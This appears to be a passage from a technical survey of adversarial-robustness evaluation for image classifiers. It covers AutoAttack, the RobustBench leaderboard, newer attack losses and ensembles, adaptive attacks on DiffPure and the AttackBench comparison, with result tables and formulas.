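|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
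| Wang and Zhang, second | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST | 98.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 96.38% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. APGD on cross-entropy alone leaves 44.75%, close to the full ensemble's 44.04%, a difference of 71 images out of 10,000. The other attacks in the ensemble broke 24 images that targeted DLR missed.

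The same evaluator would have greatly overestimated the robustness of the network that Pang and colleagues trained with a new loss but without adversarial training. Cross-entropy reduced its accuracy by only four points, to 89.48%, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. Square Attack would not have revealed this either, since it left 35.82%, more than the 31.4% in the original paper. Pang and colleagues also trained a smaller network adversarially with the same loss. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 43.48%, below the published 55.0%, so its robustness probably came mainly from the adversarial training.

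Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the image changes. FAB, which relies on a linear approximation, found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%, the same as on unmodified images. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, lower than any gradient-based attack did, and the 2019 guide lists such a result as a warning sign. The gradient-based attacks still broke 194 images that Square Attack missed, which brought accuracy under the full ensemble down to 18.50%. Even this figure is too high, because Square Attack with twice the queries and ten restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

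On the second network by Wang and Zhang, two very different attacks gave similar estimates of robust accuracy that were far too high, as Carlini-Wagner and DDN had on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The cross-entropy attack gave 69.62% and Square Attack 66.77%, both close to the published 66.9% but about 40 points above the ensemble's result.

For the MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images have no adversarial example within the budget. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it overestimates the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. The RobustBench ranking lists a CIFAR-10 network from the same paper with 32.24% proven robust accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is nearly exact on both networks, but their designers trained them to make such proofs possible, and its error could be much larger on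 other networks.

### How far each component can fall short

Croce and Hein compared each of AutoAttack's four components with the best of the four on every model and recorded its largest shortfall. This was less than 12 points for targeted DLR, on Xiao and colleagues' network, and 89 points for cross-entropy, on Pang and colleagues' network. It was 59 points for FAB. They report 70 points for Square Attack, but their appendix includes a model on which Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and targeted DLR left 0.01%, a shortfall of more than 88 points.

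Targeted DLR alone also beat the published evaluation for 45 of the 49 models. FAB did so for 39, cross-entropy for 21 and Square Attack for 17. The counts partly reflect the number of runs, since targeted DLR and FAB have nine per image and cross-entropy has one. But more runs would not have fixed cross-entropy's worst result, since five random starts had still left Pang and colleagues' network with 85.6% accuracy under attack.

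Square Attack lowered robust accuracy below the published figure for all nine MNIST models and was usually the strongest component there. Without it, the ensemble would have been noticeably weaker on MNIST, though Square Attack is seldom the strongest component on CIFAR-10.

AutoAttack also changed which defences looked best. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the highest published robust accuracies were 68.7% for Zhang and Xu's network and 66.9% for the second network by Wang and Zhang. Under AutoAttack, both were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' older network. The most robust model, at 59.53%, was an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues that used additional training data. Nearly all of the most robust models used variations on adversarial training.

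The sample is incomplete because several researchers did not reply to Croce and Hein's requests or could not supply models or code. Some of the published figures also came from only part of the test set. Neither problem could explain a 30-point drop on a model that Croce and Hein tested.

### Nine results for randomised defences

AutoAttack needs changes to test a network whose output for the same image varies from run to run. For these networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and used the untargeted losses. They made Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes, and limited the attack to 1,000 iterations. They left out FAB because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the misclassification.

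The nine results cover six CIFAR-10 models, three of which Croce and Hein tested at two budgets. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than published in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven and more than 25 in three. The accuracy of one adversarially trained model by Yang and colleagues fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. That of a model by Grathwohl and colleagues fell from 47.6% to 9.9%, although the 47.6% is Croce and Hein's estimate from the original paper's results at other budgets.

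Cross-entropy was stronger than the DLR loss in all nine cases, by up to 5.4 points. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. This helps against a randomised network, which may classify a barely misclassified input correctly on the next run. Cross-entropy failed worst on the deterministic models but was the best loss here, which is a good reason to keep it in the ensemble.

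### From a test to a public ranking

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this evaluation into a permanent ranking. Researchers submit a model, and the organisers run AutoAttack on it. The main tables cover ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and up to 4/255 on ImageNet. Another CIFAR-10 table covers ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that meet three restrictions:

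- Their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. This excludes defences that depend on rounding the input.
- They give the same output every time for the same input.
- They do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as Defense-GAN does when it searches for a similar image.

Each excluded type of defence can make a standard attack fail without making the model much more robust, and evaluating it properly usually takes an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues accepted that randomisation can improve robustness and that the restrictions may bias the ranking. They preferred reliable scores to a ranking open to every defence, and offered to lift the restrictions once someone finds a standard way to test the excluded types. The rules are narrower than those of the 2020 evaluation, which included randomised defences.

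A submission also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the organisers can keep private. Researchers who run AutoAttack themselves may list a model temporarily without supplying a copy, but the organisers mark the result as unverified.

Croce and colleagues thought new defences might adapt to AutoAttack, so they added two safeguards. The first is an automatic warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. They added it because the robust accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. The second is a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. They invite anyone with a better attack or an adaptive evaluation to contribute it to RobustBench.

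The collection of models is also useful for testing attacks. Researchers had often tried new attacks only on the networks from Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES paper. By 2021, the best two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 points, which makes it hard to tell a better attack from one fitted to that network. RobustBench let researchers test attacks on more than 80 downloadable models.

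### The leading models in 2026

As of April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ lists 98 robust models in order of best known accuracy. A large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images is first, with 73.71% robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' network, which led the 2020 evaluation, is 36th, and Mądry and colleagues' is 79th.

The second-ranked model is the same Bartoldson network with MeanSparse, an added step that removes small variations in the network's internal features. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse modifies a network by Wang and colleagues.

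| Model | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, the same with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network scores 1.57 points higher with MeanSparse than without it. The lower figure comes from APGD with BPDA, which replaces a step's gradient with a usable approximation, and is 0.61 points below the original network's score. RobustBench attributes the lower CIFAR-100 figure to the same kind of attack. This evidence suggests that the apparent improvement came from MeanSparse making AutoAttack less effective.

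The ImageNet leader is less certain. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the highest AutoAttack accuracy in that ranking as 62.12%, for a vision transformer with MeanSparse that classifies 78.80% of unmodified images correctly. MeanSparse lost its lead on both CIFAR datasets once someone adapted the attack, so its AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence that it is the most robust model. RobustBench also ranks only submitted models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claimed a record ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

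For most entries, the figure in the "best known" column is the same as AutoAttack's or only slightly lower. In the CIFAR-10 ranking, it is lower for 16 of the 98 robust models, and for 11 of those the difference is at most 0.13 points. The largest difference is 11.1 points, for Xiao and colleagues' network. But equal figures may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that the column omits stronger attack results. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever attack broke the most additional images per iteration. They chose the attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for each norm, then ran them unchanged on 45 models from RobustBench. For 29 of these, they report lower robust accuracy than the best known figure at the time.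 The notes in the 2026 CIFAR-10 ranking don't credit any of its figures to this ensemble, so "best known" seems to mean the lowest robust accuracy the organisers have recorded.

### A minimal test that became the usual one

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", to be run as part of a standard evaluation. They did not present it as the ultimate attack. Liu and colleagues made the same claim for their own ensemble.

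AutoAttack has nevertheless remained the usual way to compare defences. In 2025, researchers training robust vision transformers still used AutoAttack accuracy to compare them with RobustBench's top models, at the ranking's own perturbation budgets. In July 2026, Bunzel described AutoAttack as widely accepted and used its figures for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench tables. The newest of those models dates from 2024, so the test seems to have stayed in use while the ranking received few new entries.

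Bunzel set out to measure how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ average 93.65% on unmodified images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The choice of attack affects this comparison only by determining which ten models are included. Bunzel also names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. It ranks first by AutoAttack accuracy, but not in RobustBench's own order, which takes the adaptive attack into account.

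## Where the DLR loss and AutoAttack overstate robustness

AutoAttack's scores can be too high for two different reasons. A network trained with ordinary adversarial training usually has useful gradients, so AutoAttack finds most of the adversarial images but misses a few that a better loss or search finds. A defence with an unusual design can cause all four attacks to miss many adversarial images at once, and the score may then be many points too high.

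### Jitter and the choice of wrong class

In 2021, *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* analyzed 19 CIFAR-10 networks and introduced the Jitter loss. Under APGD with the DLR loss, most errors fell into a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. An attack that keeps choosing the usual wrong class may miss an easier one. Two of the networks also had the opposite problem from distilled networks. Their logits were so close to zero that softmax made the probabilities nearly equal, and the cross-entropy loss then changes little from step to step.

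The Jitter loss rescales the logits, applies softmax and measures how far the result is from a confident correct answer:

q = softmax(10 · z / max_i |z_i|)

L = ‖q + noise − Y‖₂

Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 10, 6 and 2, which gives q values of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. Multiplying the original logits by 100 doesn't change these q values. Adding 5 to each original logit lowers the first q value to 0.867, so the Jitter loss, unlike the DLR loss, can change when the same constant is added to every logit.

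The noise is a fresh random number for each class at every step. It changes how strongly the attack pushes towards each wrong class, so the attack sometimes targets a class with a low score. Once the attack succeeds, the loss also divides by the size of the perturbation, which makes the final perturbation smaller without affecting the success rate.

With 100 iterations of APGD, Jitter reduced accuracy further than cross-entropy, the CW loss and the DLR loss did on all 19 networks. Its median gain over the DLR loss was 1.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on a network by Jin and Rinard, one of the two with tiny logits, where accuracy was 21.3% under DLR and 7.5% under Jitter. On that network, rescaling reduced accuracy under cross-entropy from 52.3% to 18.3%, and the noise accounted for most of the remaining drop to 7.5%.

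The researchers tuned Jitter's noise level separately for each network by trying five values on 100 images, which gave it an advantage in this comparison, since AutoAttack is designed to avoid such tuning. The comparison also used the untargeted DLR loss, while AutoAttack uses the stronger targeted form. On Carmon and colleagues' network, Jitter left 60.08% accuracy, or 59.90% with five restarts of 200 iterations, and AutoAttack left 59.53%. Jitter is a better loss for a single untargeted run, but on that network it doesn't match the full AutoAttack ensemble.

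### The minimal-difference loss

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) found in *Constrained Gradient Descent* that targeted attacks can fail because the targeted CW loss compares the target's logit only with the highest of the others. When they attacked one CIFAR-10 image with class 7 as the target, the highest logit alternated between classes 8 and 9. Each time the attack lowered one, the other rose, and class 7's logit never became the highest. On one network, 226 of 512 images had a budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

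Their minimal-difference (MD) loss adds up the leads of all the classes that are ahead of the target t, and the attack minimises the sum:

MD(x, t) = Σ_i max(z_i + 10⁻¹⁵ − z_t, 0)

The tiny constant handles ties. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the third class as the target, the loss is (5 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 6. The attack lowers the logits of both leading classes at once, whereas the CW loss lowers only the first.

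Lin and colleagues ran APGD on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 16/255. With the MD loss, APGD found 0.6% to 4.5% more targeted adversarial examples than with the best of the cross-entropy, CW and DLR losses. In 10,000 attempts on a network by Ding and colleagues, it found on average 550 examples that it missed with the DLR loss, and missed 177 that it found with the DLR loss, a net gain of 3.7 percentage points in targeted success.

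Much of this gain may not carry over to robust accuracy. When the top class alternates between 8 and 9, at least one of them is wrong, so the network has misclassified the image at some step. An evaluator who accepts any wrong class would count that image as broken, so the MD loss mainly helps an attacker who needs one particular wrong class.

### MIFPE and the scale of cross-entropy

In 2023, Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, went back to cross-entropy and corrected its scale. Their loss, MIFPE, divides the logits by the gap between the two largest before applying softmax:

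MIFPE(x, y) = CE(T · z/Δ, y), where Δ = z_π1 − z_π2

MIFPE rescales the logits using Δ, the gap between the two largest, and sets T to about 1. The attack recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when it takes the gradient. With T = 1, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and so do logits of 500, 300 and 100. The two largest always end up 1 apart, so the correct class's probability can't round to 1. Unlike the CW and DLR losses, MIFPE also uses the logits of every class.

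Yu and Xu tested this loss with 100 iterations of PGD, using momentum and a shrinking step size. On 19 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0.5 to 5.0 points lower than with the DLR loss (median about 1). Accuracy was still 0.05 to 0.6 points above the best known figure in RobustBench on all 19. On some MNIST networks the gap to the best known figure was more than 3 points, which fits the strong results of Square Attack on that dataset.

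They also put MIFPE into AutoAttack itself, which lowered one network's robust accuracy from 40.22% to 39.89%. (The table's caption names the TRADES network, but the figures match Atzmon and colleagues'.)

These gains are more convincing than Yu and Xu's explanation for them. They calculate that the gradient disappears in 32-bit arithmetic when the gap between the top two logits reaches about 103. On Atzmon and colleagues' network the gap runs into the thousands, so rescaling clearly helps. On the TRADES network the gap stays below 10, so the gradient does not disappear. Yu and Xu attribute the improvement on such networks to small rounding errors that matter more near the decision boundary. But when they repeated PGD in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, its result hardly changed. If rounding were the main problem, more precise arithmetic should have helped.

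Even without rounding errors, the way MIFPE changes cross-entropy's weighting of the wrong classes could explain the gain. Suppose the logits of two wrong classes are 10 and 12 below that of the correct class. Of the gradient weight on these two classes, ordinary cross-entropy gives the closer one 88%, while MIFPE gives it 55%. Near the decision boundary, with the same logits 0.1 and 1.1 below, ordinary cross-entropy gives the closer class 73% and MIFPE gives it almost all the weight. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight over several classes early in the attack and concentrates it on one near the boundary.

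Al-Najjar and Jelasity get a similar sequence by starting APGD with cross-entropy and switching to the DLR loss. Their strongest version also spends the first few steps pushing the image away from the tenth-ranked class. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single run of this version came within 0.15 points of the much slower targeted DLR attack.

The improvement nearly disappears in an ensemble. AutoAttack pairs the targeted DLR attack with a cross-entropy run. On the eight networks where Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested that pair, replacing the cross-entropy run with their strongest version lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. Better untargeted losses save time, but they break few images that nine targeted runs would miss.

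Researchers continue to propose new objectives. *SDM* (2026) starts from the observation that, on some images, PGD reaches a higher loss than another method but only the other method causes an error. The later stages of its attack use a new ratio of probability differences to raise the probability that a wrong class can reach.

### Searching outside the budget

PGD returns the image to the allowed set after every step, and this clipping can undo part of the step's progress. Lin and colleagues' second attack, constrained gradient descent, instead lets the image leave the set and adds a penalty to the loss for each pixel value beyond its limit. The penalty resembles the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack, except that the budget is fixed. The untargeted version used a form of the CW loss and did 0.3% to 2% better on CIFAR-10 than the best earlier attack they tested. For the targeted version, they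 tuned how far outside the set the search could go, and the best starting value ranged from 1.5ε to 8ε depending on the defence.

Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, presented a version with fixed settings at the AAAI conference in 2025. Their constraint-relaxation attack pushes towards the most likely wrong classes in turn, using a difference between the losses for the correct class and the target. It works in intervals of 30 steps and halves the step size at the start of each one. With ε at 8 intensity levels, the first interval goes as follows:

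1. For ten steps, the attack may change each value by up to 12 levels.
2. For the next ten, the limit is 8 levels.
3. For one step, the limit drops to 4 levels, which pulls the image back towards the original.
4. For the last nine, the limit is 8 again.

In the second interval the limits are 10, 8, 6 and 8. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the real budget of 8 levels and checks whether the network misclassifies it, so every success is within the budget.

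The attack achieved a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models. On average, it needed 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes, the calculations that produce gradients. The saving matters because AutoAttack took about 115 hours on one graphics card to test the leading CIFAR-10 model.

The differences in robust accuracy are much smaller. Pan and colleagues list results for 50 of the models, including those with the largest differences. The median drop is 0.09 points, or nine images in 10,000, and the two attacks differ by less than 0.3 points on 47 of the 50.

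| Model | AutoAttack | Constraint relaxation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 73.59% | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues | 68.06% | 67.35% | −0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues | 67.73% | 67.55% | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 59.64% | 59.12% | −0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues | 35.15% | 34.80% | −0.35 |
| ImageNet, Amini and colleagues | 59.64% | 59.70% | +0.06 |

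These differences can reverse the order of models with similar scores. Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is 0.33 points ahead of Cui and colleagues' under AutoAttack but 0.20 points behind under constraint relaxation. The five leading CIFAR-10 models keep their order. A 0.2-point improvement over another adversarially trained network is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness, but a 2-point lead is unlikely to disappear.

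AutoAttack missed some images even when it was rerun with many different random seeds. On Cui and colleagues' network, constraint relaxation broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed in every run on ten of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other eight.

The attack probably uses so little compute largely because, after the first run, it continues only with images that it came close to breaking. AutoAttack uses its full compute budget on every image that survives. Relaxing the limit doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation and kept everything else, robust accuracy on six leading models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points, which put it within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

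### What a shorter test would miss

These results raise the question of whether AutoAttack needs all four attacks. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The next table compares success rates under ℓ∞ for an ordinary adversarially trained network and a sparse one whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients. The last column counts forward and backward passes per image.

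| Attacks used | Sparse network | Ordinary network | Passes, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 65.7% | 28.3% | 197 |
| + APGD on targeted DLR | 76.0% | 32.2% | 1,447 |
| + FAB | 76.0% | 32.3% | 3,295 |
| + Square Attack | 86.7% | 32.3% | 6,682 |

On the ordinary network, FAB and Square Attack together broke one more image and more than quadrupled the computation. Adding more attacks also helps little. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), which proposes a training method, ran a larger "plus" version of AutoAttack on its main model. This raised the attack success rate by 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation.

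On the sparse network, however, Square Attack raised the success rate by more than ten points. An evaluator who dropped it to save time could overstate the robustness of such a network, and may not know beforehand whether the network being tested is of this kind.

### Thirteen defences, each with its own attack

AutoAttack's varied attacks still cover only the failures its designers anticipated. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues instead tailored attacks to thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including detectors, ensembles and randomised defences. They circumvented all thirteen, even though the defences' designers had already tried to adapt their own attacks. Some methods worked against several defences, but none would have been enough for all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and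 that each one needs careful tuning to its defence.

Two of the thirteen defences also appear in Croce and Hein's evaluation. AutoAttack completely broke one, Pang and colleagues' network, without any adaptation, but overstated the robustness of the other, Xiao and colleagues' network. For a defence that relies on a detector, running AutoAttack on the classifier alone isn't the right test.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can automate attacks on defences. The model receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that breaks the defence. The benchmark measures each defence's remaining accuracy under attack, which averages 85.8% when the attack does nothing. The most effective approach was to ask the model for a standard attack such as PGD and then improve it step by step using the results. Giving the model the paper describing the defence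 didn't help and sometimes made the attack worse.

### Diffusion-based purification

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the clearest recent case of a defence whose robustness AutoAttack overstated. It adds random noise to each image to drown out any adversarial perturbation. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps, then reconstructs a clean image for classification.

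An attacker therefore faces an output that changes from run to run and a gradient that passes through dozens of denoising steps. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a related defence, says that computing the full gradient normally takes too much memory, and judges earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its own attack recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes longer. The attack runs PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), the gradient averaging that Athalye and colleagues had used on randomised defences.

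The quality of the gradient affects measured robustness even when the attack is otherwise the same. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) compared two ways of approximating DiffPure's gradient in AutoAttack. DiffPure's robust accuracy was much lower with the finer approximation, though the test used only 64 images.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found another cause in AutoAttack's code. The original program accepts an image as adversarial if the network misclassifies it once. If the network misclassifies an image in 30% of runs, AutoAttack may stop after one of those errors, even though the network will still classify the image correctly 70% of the time in the final test. The corrected program runs the network on each candidate 20 times and keeps the candidate with the lowest accuracy.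 The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both versions and under 20 steps of PGD, with ten gradients averaged at each step.

| Norm | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, corrected | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| ℓ2 | 81.84% | 76.37% | 75.78% |

Compared with PGD, AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's robustness by about six points under both norms, and the correction removes almost all of the difference. Most of this error came from how the program chose its final images, not from a lack of variety in the attacks. The error still shows how a test that works well on deterministic networks can fail on a different type of defence, and why a general-purpose ensemble can be weaker than a simple attack that handles randomness properly.

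An error of this size can change the ranking of families of defences. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) compared purification with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Purification had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training under AutoAttack but lower under PGD with EOT. Robust accuracy should reflect the worst case, so each defence's score should be the lower of the two.

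RobustBench's rules exclude randomised defences such as DiffPure, so the six-point error doesn't affect the benchmark's ranking. But MeanSparse met those rules and led on CIFAR-10 until someone adapted an attack to it.

### The argument over a fixed test

Supporters of AutoAttack can accept all these cases and still prefer a fixed test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack's only free setting is the number of iterations. A designer can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size, and can run it without first working out how to break the defence. An adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of whoever writes it, and a poor one makes the defence look strong. The study of thirteen defences supports this, since the designers' own adaptive attacks had all fallen short.

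AutoAttack takes little of the researcher's time, but testing one large model took 115 hours of computing, so some researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40, which produced accuracies about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. That error is several times larger than the median improvement from constraint relaxation. The paper's comparisons between models are still fair because it used the same shortened test for all of them, but its figures aren't directly comparable with those in other papers.

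Researchers also keep using AutoAttack where they know it has problems, because it makes results comparable. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), another purification defence, cites several studies that found AutoAttack overstates the robustness of diffusion defences, and one that found PGD with EOT more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare its results with those of adversarial training. Using full gradients removes one known weakness, but an evaluator also has to correct the separate flaw in the treatment of randomness.

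*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate its results, because AutoAttack combines varied attacks, one of which needs no gradients. This is reasonable for an adversarially trained network, but it doesn't hold in general. On Xiao and colleagues' network, Square Attack revealed the problem but still left the score more than 11 points too high.

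RobustBench's "best known" column can correct such errors, but only if someone submits the lower result and the organisers add it. In April 2026, the column still gave 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, although Pan and colleagues had reported a figure 0.12 points lower the year before. The difference hardly matters for that network, but a similar omission could hide a serious failure in a less familiar defence. It makes sense to use AutoAttack to compare similar networks and to require an adaptive attack whenever a defence adds a new mechanism.

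Language models have no equally accepted test. Image researchers agree on a set of allowed changes and on what counts as a wrong answer, so they can compare attacks by counting errors. But an attacker can rewrite a language model's prompt completely, and people may disagree about whether the reply is a failure, so two competent evaluations may not measure the same thing.

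## Independent comparisons of attacks and the return to whole robustness curves

People who had just designed one of the attacks ran most of the comparisons so far, and they used different networks, measures and budgets. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under one set of rules in *AttackBench*. Their benchmark is only partly independent, because some of its designers had worked on DDN, ALMA, FMN and σ-zero.

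### An equal budget for every attack

AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 queries per image and counts every forward or backward pass through the network as one query. An attack that computes one gradient per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. After reaching the limit, the attack receives only zero gradients. The benchmark also saves the closest adversarial image found during the run, because many attack programs return the last image even if an earlier one was closer.

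AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks such as APGD at ten values of ε. It doubles or halves ε until the attack has succeeded at one value and failed at another, then narrows the gap between them by binary search. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 100 steps.

Cinà and colleagues used default settings for all attacks except Carlini-Wagner. They reduced its number of steps and shortened its search for c to stay within AttackBench's query limit. The full attack can use 180,000 queries, 90 times that limit.

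### The Attack Optimality Index

To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These best distances give a robustness curve that serves as the reference for one network. Let ε₀ be the perturbation size at which the reference curve reaches zero, and ρ₀ the network's accuracy on unmodified images. If A is the area under an attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the reference curve, the attack's score is

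index = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

The score ranges from 0 for an attack that finds no adversarial examples, which leaves an area of ρ₀ε₀, to 1 for an attack that matches the best distance on every image. Cinà and colleagues call the score local optimality for one network and global optimality when averaged over several. Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and two attacks find these distances:

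| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here ρ₀ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.8. The area under each curve is the average distance, with distances above 0.8 counted as 0.8. This area is 0.533 for attack A, 0.567 for attack B and 0.5 for the reference. Attack A therefore scores (0.8 − 0.533)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.89, and attack B scores 0.78.

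Attack A wins even though its true average distance is longer, at 0.6 compared with 0.567. The index does not measure how far A overshoots 0.8 on the third image, so A would have got the same score if it had failed on that image completely.

The scores also depend on which other attacks are in the comparison. If a third attack reached 0.1 on the first image, A would drop to 0.80 and B to 0.70, although their own distances had not changed. The scale also depends on the hardest image. If every attack needed a distance of 8 on the third image, A would score 0.993 and B 0.987, even with the same distances on the other two images. Scores just below 100% can therefore hide real differences between attacks.

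### The leading attacks

The benchmark covers five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with one undefended network in each group. The table shows the highest average scores.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, over 98% |
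| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Only σ-zero has a large lead. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks are within about two points of each other, and five networks are too few to rank attacks that close. APGD does well under three norms, although Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed budget. But it can be slow. On ImageNet under ℓ1, it took about three times as long as PDPGD and scored less than a point higher.

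Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues think these features help make an attack effective. Their evidence comes from comparing complete attacks, which also differ in many other ways.

### Carlini-Wagner in five libraries

Carlini-Wagner isn't in the top five under any norm on either dataset. Its ℓ2 results depend heavily on which implementation is used. In the next table, ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and AdvLib is a library that Rony helped write. The sparse network uses the same defence as Xiao and colleagues' network. Each cell gives the index, with the success rate at any distance in brackets, and the last column averages the index over all five CIFAR-10 networks.

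| Library | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Sparse | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% (100%) | 94.4% (99.9%) | 79.0% (94.8%) | 81.8% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% (100%) | 94.4% (100%) | 67.3% (99.3%) | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% (100%) | 95.5% (99.2%) | 61.2% (59.8%) | 78.3% |
| ART | 84.8% (99.5%) | 68.8% (61.2%) | 58.0% (36.9%) | 69.4% |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3% (100%) | 84.4% (72.9%) | 69.3% (51.4%) | 64.8% |

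On the undefended and adversarially trained networks, the first three libraries' versions are three or four points below the best attack, a good result with about a ninetieth of the attack's usual maximum budget. The other two libraries' versions do much worse. On the adversarially trained network, ART's version failed on 39% of images even with no limit on distance, while Foolbox's succeeded on all of them.

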